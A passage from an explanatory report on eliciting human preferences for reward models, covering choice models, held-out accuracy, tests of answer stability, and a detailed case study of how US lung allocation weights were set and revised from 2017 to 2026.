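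*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) used the response times of 227 crowdworkers who compared chatbot answers. The method ranks each worker's comparisons from fastest to slowest and fits utilities that differ more for the faster choices. Ranking each worker separately avoids mistaking slow reading for weak preferences. Response times did not help, however. One possible reason is that the workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify them, which lengthened the recorded times.

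Agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked better as a measure of preference strength than workers' own statements that a preference was slight or clear. Using agreement raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points over a Bradley-Terry model. Using workers' statements raised it by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance. But agreement can't be used to model a single stakeholder, and it measures how many people share a preference rather than how strongly any of them holds it.

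In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to estimate the average preference of a pool of anonymous people. Their method estimates the barrier from the data, and it worked on simulated data and on one set of real choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Their main analysis assumes that everyone has the same barrier, but the hasty and careful doctors have different ones.

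### Combining different signals

A designer may have both a doctor's survey answers and records of the doctor's past decisions. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show how to combine them by treating every signal as a choice. For each signal, the designer specifies the options the person had, what each option would lead to, and how consistently the person chooses. Someone who switches off a moving robot, for example, has chosen between a robot that stands still and one that continues on its path. The designer can infer that the person probably prefers the robot to stand still.

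If a person with reward function R chooses option c, the probability of that choice is

P(c | R) = exp(k · R(c)) / Σ exp(k · R(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ and each type of signal has its own k. To combine signals, the designer multiplies their probabilities by the prior probability of R, then rescales the results for all the candidate reward functions so that they add up to 1.

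Suppose a doctor cares mostly about either years of life gained or waiting time, and the designer considers both equally likely. In a survey, the doctor chooses a patient who would gain more years over one who has waited longer. Under each hypothesis, the patient who does better on the factor she cares about is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. Hospital records show that she once gave a kidney to the candidate who had waited longest, over one who would gain the most years and a third who was worth 0.5 under both hypotheses. The designer sets k at 1 for the survey and 2 for the record, reasoning that real decisions are more careful.

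| Signal | Probability if years gained matter most | Probability if waiting time matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answer, k = 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Recorded decision, k = 2 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Recorded decision, k = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

With k at 2 for the record, the products are 0.73 × 0.09 = 0.066 for years gained and 0.27 × 0.67 = 0.18 for waiting time. The probability that the doctor cares mostly about years gained is therefore 0.066/(0.066 + 0.18), or 27 per cent. But perhaps she made the decision in a hurry at the end of a shift, and the right k is 0.5. The probability would then be 62 per cent, and the designer would have reached the opposite conclusion by overestimating the reliability of one record.

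More records would make this worse, because an inflated k gives each one too much weight. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the signals are independent given R. If the doctor was following a hospital rule, ten similar decisions are closer to one piece of evidence about the rule than to ten about her preferences. If the other two candidates were unavailable that day, the record is no evidence of her preferences.

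A designer can estimate k by repeating questions. But impulsive clicks may be very regular, and the resulting high k would give the most weight to the signal with the largest elicitation gap. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

### When other options affect the choice

Bradley-Terry and its extension to longer lists assume that adding an option cannot make an existing one more popular. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, describe a hypothetical case in which it does. Offered trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee, 70 per cent of people choose Paris and 30 per cent choose London. Adding a London trip without coffee raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40 per cent.

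If everyone else still chooses Paris, a model fitted to the longer list puts Paris ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, while one fitted to the original pair puts it ahead by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The estimated preference is about half as strong with the longer list, even though the trips are the same.

De Peuter and colleagues build on a cognitive model in which such effects arise because people have stable utilities but perceive them imprecisely, so they also compare the options attribute by attribute. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, and a person who is unsure how good each trip is can reasonably treat this as a sign that the trip with coffee is good. Some researchers instead take such effects as evidence that people have no stable preferences.

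Calculating choice probabilities from this model is too slow in practice, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate it. They also built a hybrid that lets the average attributes of the available options shift the weight on each attribute. They compared both versions with Bradley-Terry and the linear context logit, an existing model that adds the same kind of shift to Bradley-Terry. The data came from people choosing hotels, cars and rental properties, and judging which voting districts were most compact.

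Of the models compared, the hybrid best predicted new choices of hotels, districts and properties. Its prediction error, measured by how improbable people's actual choices were under the model, was 4 to 6 per cent lower than Bradley-Terry's. For cars, its error was only 1 per cent lower, and the linear context logit did better than the hybrid. De Peuter and colleagues suspect they had too few sets of cars to train their networks well.

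The cognitive model's advantage was also clear with little data. In a test that reused the answers of 75 participants in the property study, an adaptive method chose up to 25 questions for each person. After every question, both versions of the cognitive model predicted the remaining answers better than the other models did. But both versions work only when every question has the same number of options, so they can't be used on many real records.

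### How people judge a sequence of events

When a decision involves many steps, a designer may ask people to compare whole sequences of steps. Most methods assume that people prefer the sequence with the higher summed reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, describes an alternative in which people judge a sequence by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones.

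Their example is a vehicle that loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal, which ends the task. Suppose the goal is five moves away, so the best possible total is 45. In one clip, the vehicle makes three moves towards the goal. In another, it makes three moves away and picks up a coin.

| Clip | Summed reward | Best total still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
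| Towards the goal | −3 | 45 | 0 |
| Away from the goal, with a coin | −2 | 40 | 5 |

Someone who judges by regret prefers the first clip. If the designer assumes that the person judges by summed reward, the clips differ only in the coin, so the fitted value of a coin will be negative. The vehicle will then avoid coins that the person wants it to collect.

The reward's zero point matters here too. When all the clips have three moves, adding 2 points per move doesn't change the difference in summed reward between any two clips. But each move now scores +1 instead of −1, so a vehicle that maximises its total reward may drive around indefinitely instead of finishing.

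People might also judge a sequence by how much it changed their prospects, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the change in expected return. This differs from regret when outcomes depend partly on chance. For example, the lender who values refusal at 0.85 and repayment at 1 might receive an application for a loan with an 80 per cent chance of repayment. If the system grants the loan and the borrower repays it, the decision has a regret of 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05, but the lender's expected return has risen by 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. Refusing would have been better judged by regret, but the loan was better judged by summed reward or by the change in expected return.

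According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that regret explained a set of human preferences better than summed reward did, and produced reward functions closer to what people wanted. The task involved no chance, so the result cannot show whether people judged by regret or by the change in expected return. A designer who asks lenders to review past loans would need to know which of the two they use, because someone who judges by results will favor lucky decisions. Summed reward remains popular partly because it is simpler to fit.

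### What held-out accuracy shows

Held-out accuracy is the share of answers a reward model predicts correctly among those not used to fit it. High accuracy shows that the model has learned patterns that carry over to similar questions. Accuracy can be low even for a good model if the answers are noisy. If a doctor randomly chooses A 75 per cent of the time and B the rest, even a perfect model can predict only 75 per cent of her answers.

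Accuracy also measures only whether the model picks the right winner, so it cannot distinguish a model that puts the lender's value for refusal at 0.5 from one that puts it at 0.85. Scoring the predicted probabilities is a stricter test, but the hasty and careful doctors would still get identical scores. Some models predict the winner of each pair directly, without giving each option a utility. These can be accurate even for someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but they provide no utilities for the expected-reward formula.

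Kaufmann and colleagues therefore propose a separate measure of preference strength. It is the correlation, across pairs of options, between the true and predicted sizes of the difference in utility. A model that has learned nothing about strength scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, regardless of how many winners it predicts correctly. Calculating the measure exactly requires the true utilities, which are available only in simulations.

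A model can predict choices better than another model but recover utilities less accurately. In the district data, the linear context logit predicted held-out choices better than the basic cognitive model. De Peuter and colleagues then compared each model's utilities with rankings of districts that small groups had made separately. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the cognitive model scored 0.62 and the linear context logit 0.29. This comparison used only six sets of rankings, and the researchers had first refitted both models with extra constraints. Still, a designer who relied on held-out choices would have picked the model whose utilities matched the rankings less well.

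## Stated and inferred priorities compared: US lung allocation

Before the United States changed its rules for allocating donor lungs in 2023, officials used a survey and an analysis of past rankings to try to measure how much each attribute of a patient should count. The results differed widely, with the patient's distance from the donor getting 81 per cent of the weight in the analysis and 10 per cent in the survey. A committee wrote the new allocation formula rather than having software learn a model from data, but the committee had to interpret the same kinds of evidence that go into a reward model.

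Under the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) rule in force from November 2017, a computer sorted the candidates for each adult donor's lungs into 36 classes. Patients whose transplant hospital was within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital came first, followed by those in five increasingly distant zones. Within each zone, the computer sorted patients by age group and blood type, and then by lung allocation score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and counted medical urgency twice as heavily as expected survival after the transplant. A patient with a score of 90 whose hospital was 251 nautical miles away therefore ranked below a patient with a score of 30 whose hospital was within 250.

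OPTN wanted to replace the classes with a single score that adds up points for every attribute, so that great need could make up for a few extra miles from the donor. This approach, which OPTN called continuous distribution, required a weight for each attribute.

### What the survey found

*Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the results of a survey that OPTN ran in summer 2020. The survey used the analytic hierarchy process to compare six attributes: medical urgency, survival after transplant, being hard to match biologically, being under 18, having donated an organ, and "placement efficiency", which covers the cost and difficulty of getting lungs to a distant hospital. The 196 participants took eight minutes on average; 44 per cent worked in transplant hospitals and 31 per cent were patients or their relatives.

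The groups disagreed about how to weigh urgency against survival, but they all gave survival more weight than it had in the old score, which weighted urgency at 67 per cent and survival at 33 per cent. When participants divided the weight between these two factors, the general public gave urgency 36 per cent and survival 64 per cent, while transplant hospital staff gave urgency 56 per cent and survival 44 per cent.

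Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. These staff also gave placement efficiency more weight than any other group did, perhaps because they arrange the placements.

Alcorn also found wide variation within the groups. Some patients and hospital staff chose extreme values in favour of urgency, and others chose extreme values in favour of survival. A moderate average can therefore come from people with strong, opposing views.

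Some participants' comments show that they answered a different question from the one asked. The survey described survival as living for at least one year after the transplant, but one participant wrote that they took it to mean two or three years. Another rated placement efficiency as strongly more important than urgency, then commented that location should not be a key factor.

### Weights inferred from the old rule

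OPTN also commissioned an analysis of its own records. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, took 6,466 rankings that the old algorithm had produced for adult donors' lungs in 2018, with an average of 402 patients in each. They fitted a rank-ordered logistic regression, which is the Plackett-Luce model with attribute weights. The result was

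score = 0.040 × (lung allocation score) − 0.007 × (distance in miles) − 1.601 (if the patient is under 12) ± 1.008 (plus if the patient's blood type is identical to the donor's, minus if it is not)

To measure importance, Stewart and colleagues calculated how far each attribute could move the score between its best and worst values. Dividing by the total gives each attribute's share:

share of attribute k = |βₖ| × rangeₖ / Σⱼ |βⱼ| × rangeⱼ

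The greatest distance between a patient and a donor in the data was 4,415 miles. The table shows how the 81 per cent is calculated, and how it changes if the maximum distance is 250 miles and everything else stays the same.

| Attribute | Largest effect on the score | Share | Largest effect, distances up to 250 miles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung allocation score | 3.849 | 10% | 3.849 | 42% |
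| Age | 1.601 | 4% | 1.601 | 17% |
| Blood type | 2.016 | 5% | 2.016 | 22% |
| Distance | 30.907 | 81% | 1.750 | 19% |
| Total | 38.373 | 100% | 9.216 | 100% |

The coefficient on distance is the same in both versions. If distances stop at 1,000 miles, the share is 48 per cent. Alcorn notes that 4,415 miles may be infeasible and that distance still came first with "less extreme distances". With these coefficients, distance outweighs the lung allocation score only if the range exceeds 550 miles.

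Exchange rates avoid this problem because they don't depend on the range. In the fitted score, 25 points on the lung allocation score are worth 143 miles, whether the furthest patient is 250 or 4,415 miles away. A committee can discuss whether that trade is reasonable, but it can't judge whether 81 per cent is too much without knowing the range of distances used to calculate it.

The survey had the same weakness, because it asked people to compare general goals, such as "Improve Placement Efficiency", without giving distances. Two people with the same preferences could answer differently if one pictured 100 miles and the other 2,000, so the 10 per cent is no easier to interpret than the 81 per cent.

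### What the old rankings can and cannot reveal

The fitted score gives every extra mile the same weight. Under the old rule, distance made no difference within a zone but overrode everything else across a zone boundary. Stewart and colleagues therefore describe their coefficient as a blend of zero and infinite importance. Even the 19 per cent for distances up to 250 miles comes from the straight line they fitted, since the old rule ignored distance inside that circle.

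On average, the fitted score put about 90 per cent of pairs of patients in the same order as the old rule. Many of the reversals came near zone boundaries. In one example, a patient with a lung allocation score of 50 was 200 miles away and a patient with a score of 90 was 251 miles away. The old rule put the first patient ahead, but the fitted score put the second ahead, by 2.85 to 1.61. Stewart and colleagues regard this as an improvement, so the fitted score reflects both the old rule and a judgement about what that rule should have been.

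The choice model also assumes that the rankings contain random noise, but the old algorithm had none. The apparent noise comes from fitting a straight line to distance, which the algorithm grouped into zones. With 2.6 million ranked patients in the data, the standard error on the distance coefficient was below 0.001. More rankings would have made the estimate more precise but would not have corrected this mismatch.

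The rankings also don't show why distance counted for so much. Lungs deteriorate outside the body, and surgical teams have to travel to collect them. A policymaker who cared only about successful transplants would still have favoured nearby patients. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred weights may not match what policymakers intended. They also point out that machines that preserve lungs during transport could justify a lower weight on distance. This would be true even if nobody's values had changed.

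The inferred and stated weights don't always refer to the same thing either. The table compares both sets with the weights of OPTN's Lung Transplantation Committee, whose members also took the survey, and with those OPTN eventually adopted. The community figures weight six groups of participants equally.

| Attribute | Inferred from old rule | Community survey | Lung committee, 2020 | Adopted in 2021 |
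|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7% | 18% | 27% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% | 25% |
| Age | 4% | 22% | 26% | 20% |
| Biology | 5% | 18% | 10% (probably 19%) | 15% |
| Past living donor | – | 11% | 9% | 5% |
| Distance or placement efficiency | 81% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The committee's published figures add up to only 91 per cent. The 10 per cent for biology is probably a misprint for 19, which would also agree with Alcorn's total for the committee's weight on equity.

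The two figures for age have opposite meanings. The inferred 4 per cent is a weight against children under 12, because the old rule put them behind older patients for adult donors' lungs, while the survey's 22 per cent is a weight for giving under-18s priority. The old rule did favour children for lungs from child donors. For biology, the old rule favoured patients whose blood type was identical to the donor's, whereas the survey asked about helping patients who are hard to match because of blood type, height or immune sensitisation. A table of importance weights doesn't show these differences because it has no plus or minus signs.

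### From the weights to a new score

The committee used the inferred weights to describe existing policy and the survey as evidence of what people wanted instead. It decided to concentrate on the attributes where the weights and the survey disagreed most (OPTN, 2020). At its next meeting, it discussed exchange rates (OPTN, 2020) before its members took the survey again.

The OPTN (2020) minutes for 23 October record that one member worried about changing too much at once and suggested keeping the existing weight on proximity, which staff put at about 80 per cent. The effect of that weight depends on how quickly points fall with distance. If 80 of 100 points fell evenly over 4,415 miles, a patient would lose 4.5 points over the first 250 miles, compared with 20 if they fell evenly over 1,000 miles.

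The committee also wanted to know how different weights would affect patients. In *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) simulated the old rule and six possible scores on two years of data. They predicted 435 deaths on the waiting list under the old rule. With equal weights on urgency and survival, they predicted 260 deaths if placement efficiency had 10 per cent of the weight and 280 if it had 20 per cent. With twice as much weight on urgency as on survival, these figures fell to 231 and 247.

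In December 2021, with these results available, OPTN's Board adopted equal weights for urgency and post-transplant survival, with 10 per cent for placement efficiency. It accepted 29 more predicted waiting-list deaths than in the version with the fewest, in exchange for more transplants for patients likely to live long afterwards. The survey partly supports this choice, since the community gave urgency and survival almost the same weight. The simulation later turned out to have a fault, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

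The new score took effect on 9 March 2023. In its first year, the transplant rate rose by 16 per cent, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution*. The rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant fell by 29 per cent, from 24 to 17. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* found no change in survival six months after transplant. Women's transplant rate rose from 0.68 to 0.84 times men's, after adjustment for other differences, according to HealthDay's *Women continue to be less likely to receive lung transplants than men*.

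These comparisons are between time periods, so some of the improvement may have other causes. The 2024 annual report by OPTN/SRTR, for example, describes a large increase in available donors. Even if the score caused all of the improvement, fewer deaths would not show that people want urgency and survival to count equally. The version with double weight on urgency might have reduced deaths further.

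### The correction for blood type O

Patients with blood type O did worse at first. They received 276 transplants in the first three months, down from 308 in the three months before the change. The simulation had predicted that their transplant rate would rise. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, explain that the simulation had let these patients receive lungs from donors of every blood type, although they can normally accept lungs only from type O donors.

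The fault was in the prediction of outcomes (the outcome model f in the framework of Vineis and colleagues), not in the elicited preferences (the reward model q). Comparing the prediction with three months of real transplants revealed the fault, which surveying thousands more people about their priorities would not have done.

The original points scale made matters worse. Blood type nominally counted for 5 of the 100 points, but type O patients got only 0.455, and no other blood type got more. That figure fits a curve that OPTN still uses for immune sensitisation:

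points = 5 × (100^p − 1)/99

where p is the share of donors whose lungs the patient cannot accept. At p = 0.5, the formula gives 0.455. Only a patient who could accept no donor at all would get the full 5 points, so most of the weight on blood type applied to a range that no patient occupied.

On 27 September 2023, OPTN gave type O patients the full 5 points and raised type B from 0.24 to 2.24 and type A from 0.05 to 0.30. The nominal weight stayed at 5 per cent. Lyden and colleagues found that the transplant rate for type O patients then rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 47) but remained the lowest of any blood type.

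They also estimated what would have happened if the new points had applied from the start. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants and had 4.6 fewer deaths, while patients with types A and B would have had 4.8 more deaths. Total deaths would have stayed at about 105. The case for the correction therefore rests on fairness between blood types, and the simulation's error doesn't determine how much weight that fairness should get.

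### The dispute over distance

In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration, which oversees OPTN, reported that procurement organisations were increasingly passing over patients at the top of the list to offer lungs to others further down. The rise coincided with the new score. According to minutes of the lung committee's 17 November meeting (OPTN, 2025), the agency's representatives said that compliance had fallen where the score had changed allocation most, particularly in the Northeast and Midwest. The committee's vice chair suggested that procurement organisations may take shortcuts because a long list with many hospitals near the top is slow to work through.

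This could mean that the survey had given too little weight to the practical difficulties of placing lungs, but the cause is disputed. Committee members pointed out at the same meeting that compliance had improved in the previous two months with no change to the score. Twelve members recommended leaving the score alone while monitoring continued. When asked which change they would choose if the Board insisted on one, nine picked a 15 per cent weight for placement efficiency with a new distance scale, and three abstained. Three days later the Board approved that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025).

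The weight on placement efficiency rose from 10 to 15 per cent, and the other weights shrank by about a twentieth. The formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) show that the new scale also redistributed the points.

| Distances of the two patients | Difference in points, 2023 scales | Difference in points, 2026 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 250 miles | 1.4 | 2.1 |
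| 0 and 1,000 miles | 2.8 | 11.3 |
| 400 and 1,000 miles | 1.3 | 9.0 |

The weight rose by half, but the penalty for being 1,000 miles away quadrupled. Suppose a type O donor's lungs could go to a type O patient 1,000 miles away or a type AB patient 400 miles away, and the two are otherwise alike. The type O patient used to score 3.7 points higher than the type AB patient and now scores 4.3 points lower. The two percentages are not enough to predict this reversal, and a survey that collected only percentages could not show whether people would approve of it.

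The new score took effect on 7 May 2026 and will lapse after 12 months unless the Board makes it permanent. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, objects that the Board overrode its own experts and did not hold the usual public consultation first. It also cites a warning from the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation that the change could reduce access for type O and highly sensitised patients. Public comment closed on 3 July 2026.

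OPTN had planned similar scores for other organs, and in 2020 its kidney committee welcomed the lung project as a possible model. Work on the other organs was on hold in November 2025, when Board members discussed what the lung decision would mean for restarting it.

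## Testing whether the answers reflect a preference

People usually answer a survey question whether or not they have a view on it, and a reward model can fit their answers either way. Checking the model against held-out answers does not show whether people had a view, so designers also have to test the answers. The table lists five tests in an order that suits most projects. The first three need only changes to the survey, while the last two need data on what people do.

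| Test | What a failure may reveal | What a pass does not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Noise, indifference, a change of mind, or no view at all | A bias or misreading that is the same every time |
| Change the wording or order | Answers that depend on presentation | A bias that every version shares |
| Offer "no preference" | Answers people gave only because they had to | People who guess anyway |
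| Compare reports with choices | Stated priorities that play no part in a person's choices | The same mistake in both |
| Predict later behaviour | Answers that do not carry over to real decisions | Behaviour that departs from what the person wants |

### Repeating the question

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and attributes in varying order. The larger of the two studies included 52 people in its analysis and described each patient by five attributes. On average, people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on three easy comparisons and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three hard ones. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

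These percentages can make people seem more consistent than they are. Someone who gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, will give different answers on two occasions 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Someone who answered the same question ten times by flipping a coin would give their most common answer 62 per cent of the time on average.

Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's attribute weights and found that answers to the hard comparisons were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Haste does not seem to explain the changes in answers, since people took 1.4 to 4.6 seconds longer on average when they departed from their usual answer in the hard comparisons. The number of attributes does not explain them either, since the patients in one of the easy comparisons differed on all five.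 The instability of close decisions is awkward for designers because those decisions reveal the most about a person's weights, whereas almost any sensible weights would fit the answers to the easy comparisons.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. On average, models of two sessions by the same person agreed on 80 per cent of the pairs. Some disagreement was inevitable because each session had only 60 answers. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated people who followed one fixed rule without error. Models of two sessions by the same simulated person agreed on 89 per cent of the pairs, so roughly half of the disagreement in the real data could have appeared even if everyone had been perfectly consistent.

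Models of different people agreed on 73 per cent of the pairs, compared with 80 per cent for single-session models of the same person. This small gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with one another, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, which made them less noisy than the single-session models.

### Instability and predictive accuracy

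*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar survey with eight attributes and up to five sessions, about two days apart. The 404 people in the analysis completed at least three sessions and departed from their usual answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. The survey began with 1,410 people, so those who remained may have been more careful than most. Answers were again less stable when the decision was close. Here the researchers estimated the weights only from questions they had not repeated, so the unstable answers themselves cannot have produced the link between closeness and instability.

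They then trained a separate model on each person's answers and tested it on that person's held-out answers. They split participants at the median on two measures: how often their answers changed, and how much the models trained on their successive sessions disagreed. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. A single model trained on everyone's answers reduced the difference to 5 points but made more errors in every group.

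Since even a perfect model can predict only a person's usual answer, repeated questions show how accurate any model can be. Suppose a person gives that answer with probability p each time. Two answers to the same question then match with probability

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives the highest accuracy that any model can reach on that question:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response both times in 68 per cent of comparisons. The rate was 59 per cent when they had at first called one response only slightly better. A match rate of 68 per cent gives a limit of (1 + √0.36)/2 = 80 per cent, or less if the questions differ in difficulty. The formula is only a rough guide here because people could also call two responses "about the same".

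Noise also harms training, because the model treats every departure from a person's usual answer as evidence about their weights. Collecting more answers reduces this harm but does not raise the limit on accuracy.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's questions, with at least 20 other questions in between, so that everyone answers at least 15 to 20 questions twice. In a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, 500 repeats would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Fifteen to 20 repeats per person are enough to spot someone who answers almost at random, but not to rank careful people by consistency. If a person's answers match on 16 of 20 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their consistency runs from about 58 to 92 per cent.

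### Noise or learning

A changed answer may be a mistake, or it may show that the person has learned something. Suppose two doctors answer the same question in ten sessions. One chooses patient A in the first five and patient B in the last five, while the other switches back and forth. Both choose A half the time, so a model that doesn't include dates gives the two patients equal utilities for both doctors. But the first doctor will probably choose B next time, while the second doctor's next choice is unpredictable.

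Keswani and colleagues found signs of both patterns. People with steady answers relied increasingly on their most important attribute as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or grown tired and looked for a shortcut. The least stable people kept using many attributes and changed the weights from session to session. Models of their answers mostly became less accurate over time, which suggests their preferences were drifting. Across all participants, agreement between models of different sessions fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

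Which answers a designer should use depends on why people's answers change across sessions. If the changes are noise, the best estimate is an average over all the sessions. If people are learning and R is what they would want after reflection, the later answers are better evidence, and averaging in the earlier ones adds error. If people are getting tired, the earlier answers are better.

Designers often cannot tell from choices alone which explanation is right, but asking the same question twice in each session helps. If a person's answers match within each session but differ between sessions, their view has probably changed. Designers can then ask for reasons, which led some people in the kidney interviews to revise their views immediately.

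Repeating the questions cannot reveal a constant error. A lender who rates refusal at 0.5 in every session will pass a consistency test even if their latent value is 0.85.

### Changing the wording and the order

Designers can find some constant errors by asking the same question in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100. In 17 per cent of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

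Some of this difference may be noise. Nobody in PluriHarms rated exactly the same request twice, so we do not know how much a person's ratings of the same request vary. If 10 per cent of exact repeats also differed by more than 30 points, the wording would explain only about 7 of the 17 percentage points. Designers therefore need exact repeats alongside the reworded questions.

Researchers also need to make sure that the two versions of a question mean the same thing. For example, "Is this response accurate and complete?" adds a criterion to "Is this response accurate?" A single researcher decided which requests in PluriHarms were equivalent, and the raters may have seen differences that the researcher did not.

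Designers need to check separately for order effects. In the kidney surveys, the researchers shuffled the patients between repeats, so someone who always picked the patient on the left would seem to answer at random. To separate this habit from noise, designers can repeat some pairs in the same order and others in reverse. If answers match much less often when the order is reversed, position is affecting them. Order effects can be small. In the survey of priorities that Chen and colleagues analysed, an attribute's place in the list changed its average importance by at most 1.4 points out of 100.

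None of these checks will detect differences in how people understand a question if each person answers consistently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, so an average of their answers would mix two different qualities. Designers can find such differences by asking people what they took the question to mean. One participant in the lung survey volunteered this information in a comment, but most people will not.

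### Allowing people to have no preference

A forced choice can hide the difference between a doctor who considers two patients equally deserving, one who has never thought about the matter, and one who has strong reasons on both sides. All three may split their answers evenly, and a Bradley-Terry model will then give the two patients equal utilities for each doctor.

Designers can distinguish doctors who consider the options equally good from those who can't judge by offering "equally good" and "I can't judge" as separate answers, with space for reasons. The system can use "equally good" as a value, but it can't use "I can't judge", so the designer has to leave that answer out or give the doctor more information and ask again. If many people say they can't judge, the question itself may be unclear.

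In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse showed that people often answer survey questions without having a view. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. When people answered the same questions about several political issues months apart, their two sets of answers were only weakly related. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, survey results change greatly when researchers add an "I don't know" option.

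But some people will use the option to avoid a hard question, as some of the Dutch diabetes patients may have done, and others will guess even though they could decline. Boerstler and colleagues also point out that when a decision-maker is indifferent between two kidney patients, the patients still care who is chosen.

### Four types of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort the answers people give when rating AI systems into four types. A non-attitude has no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artefact results from a misunderstanding or careless reading. A genuine preference is a real attitude, although it may be unsettled.

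They applied this scheme to PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings that Chen and colleagues also used. They found 44 cases in which the same person rated an identical response at least 15 points apart on different occasions.

| Type | Example | Ratings by one person | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
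| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply that agreed with a political opinion | 63, 85 | 1 | Keep |

The counts do not show how common each type is among all answers, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ones. They also classified these largely by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. For this reason, they labeled all 18 inconsistencies about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. If someone found a greeting charming one day and irritating the next, their answers would be misclassified.

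### What happens when designers remove inconsistent people

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested how much inconsistent raters affect the results in PluriHarms. For each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected from a random set of the same person's ratings

They then simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether each request was harmful. Removing raters whose inconsistency was above the median flipped the majority label for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent raters rated harm 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the panels stricter.

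This shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that the filter removed bad answers. The formula compares ratings of different requests, not repeated ratings of the same one. Suppose two people rate five requests about cruelty to animals, from mild to graphic. One gives 95, 95, 100, 100 and 100, a variance of 6. The other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, a variance of 800. If the expected variance is 1,000 for both, their inconsistency scores are 0.006 and 0.8. The formula rates the second person as far less consistent, but that person may be better at telling mild requests from serious ones.

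Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of only consistent raters produced different labels for 17 requests, and panels of only inconsistent raters did so for 11. Removing a random half of the raters would probably also have flipped some labels, so attributing the 18.6 per cent to inconsistency would require that comparison.

Filtering out participants with unstable answers can remove people with real but unsettled views, and these people may differ systematically from the rest. In PluriHarms, they were more permissive. In the larger kidney survey, people who weighed many attributes changed their answers more often than people who relied on a few. If designers removed the least stable participants, the surrogate would shift towards the preferences of people who decide by one or two attributes, even if the others had thought harder. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering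 produces better reward models, and they recommend reviewing each case before excluding anyone.

### Comparing reports with choices

People who answer consistently may still describe their choices inaccurately. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions to score how much each attribute had influenced them, then compared the scores with weights inferred from their choices. The gaps were largest among people with the most consistent answers, who relied on few attributes but reported using more. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the attributes or described their strategy in words.

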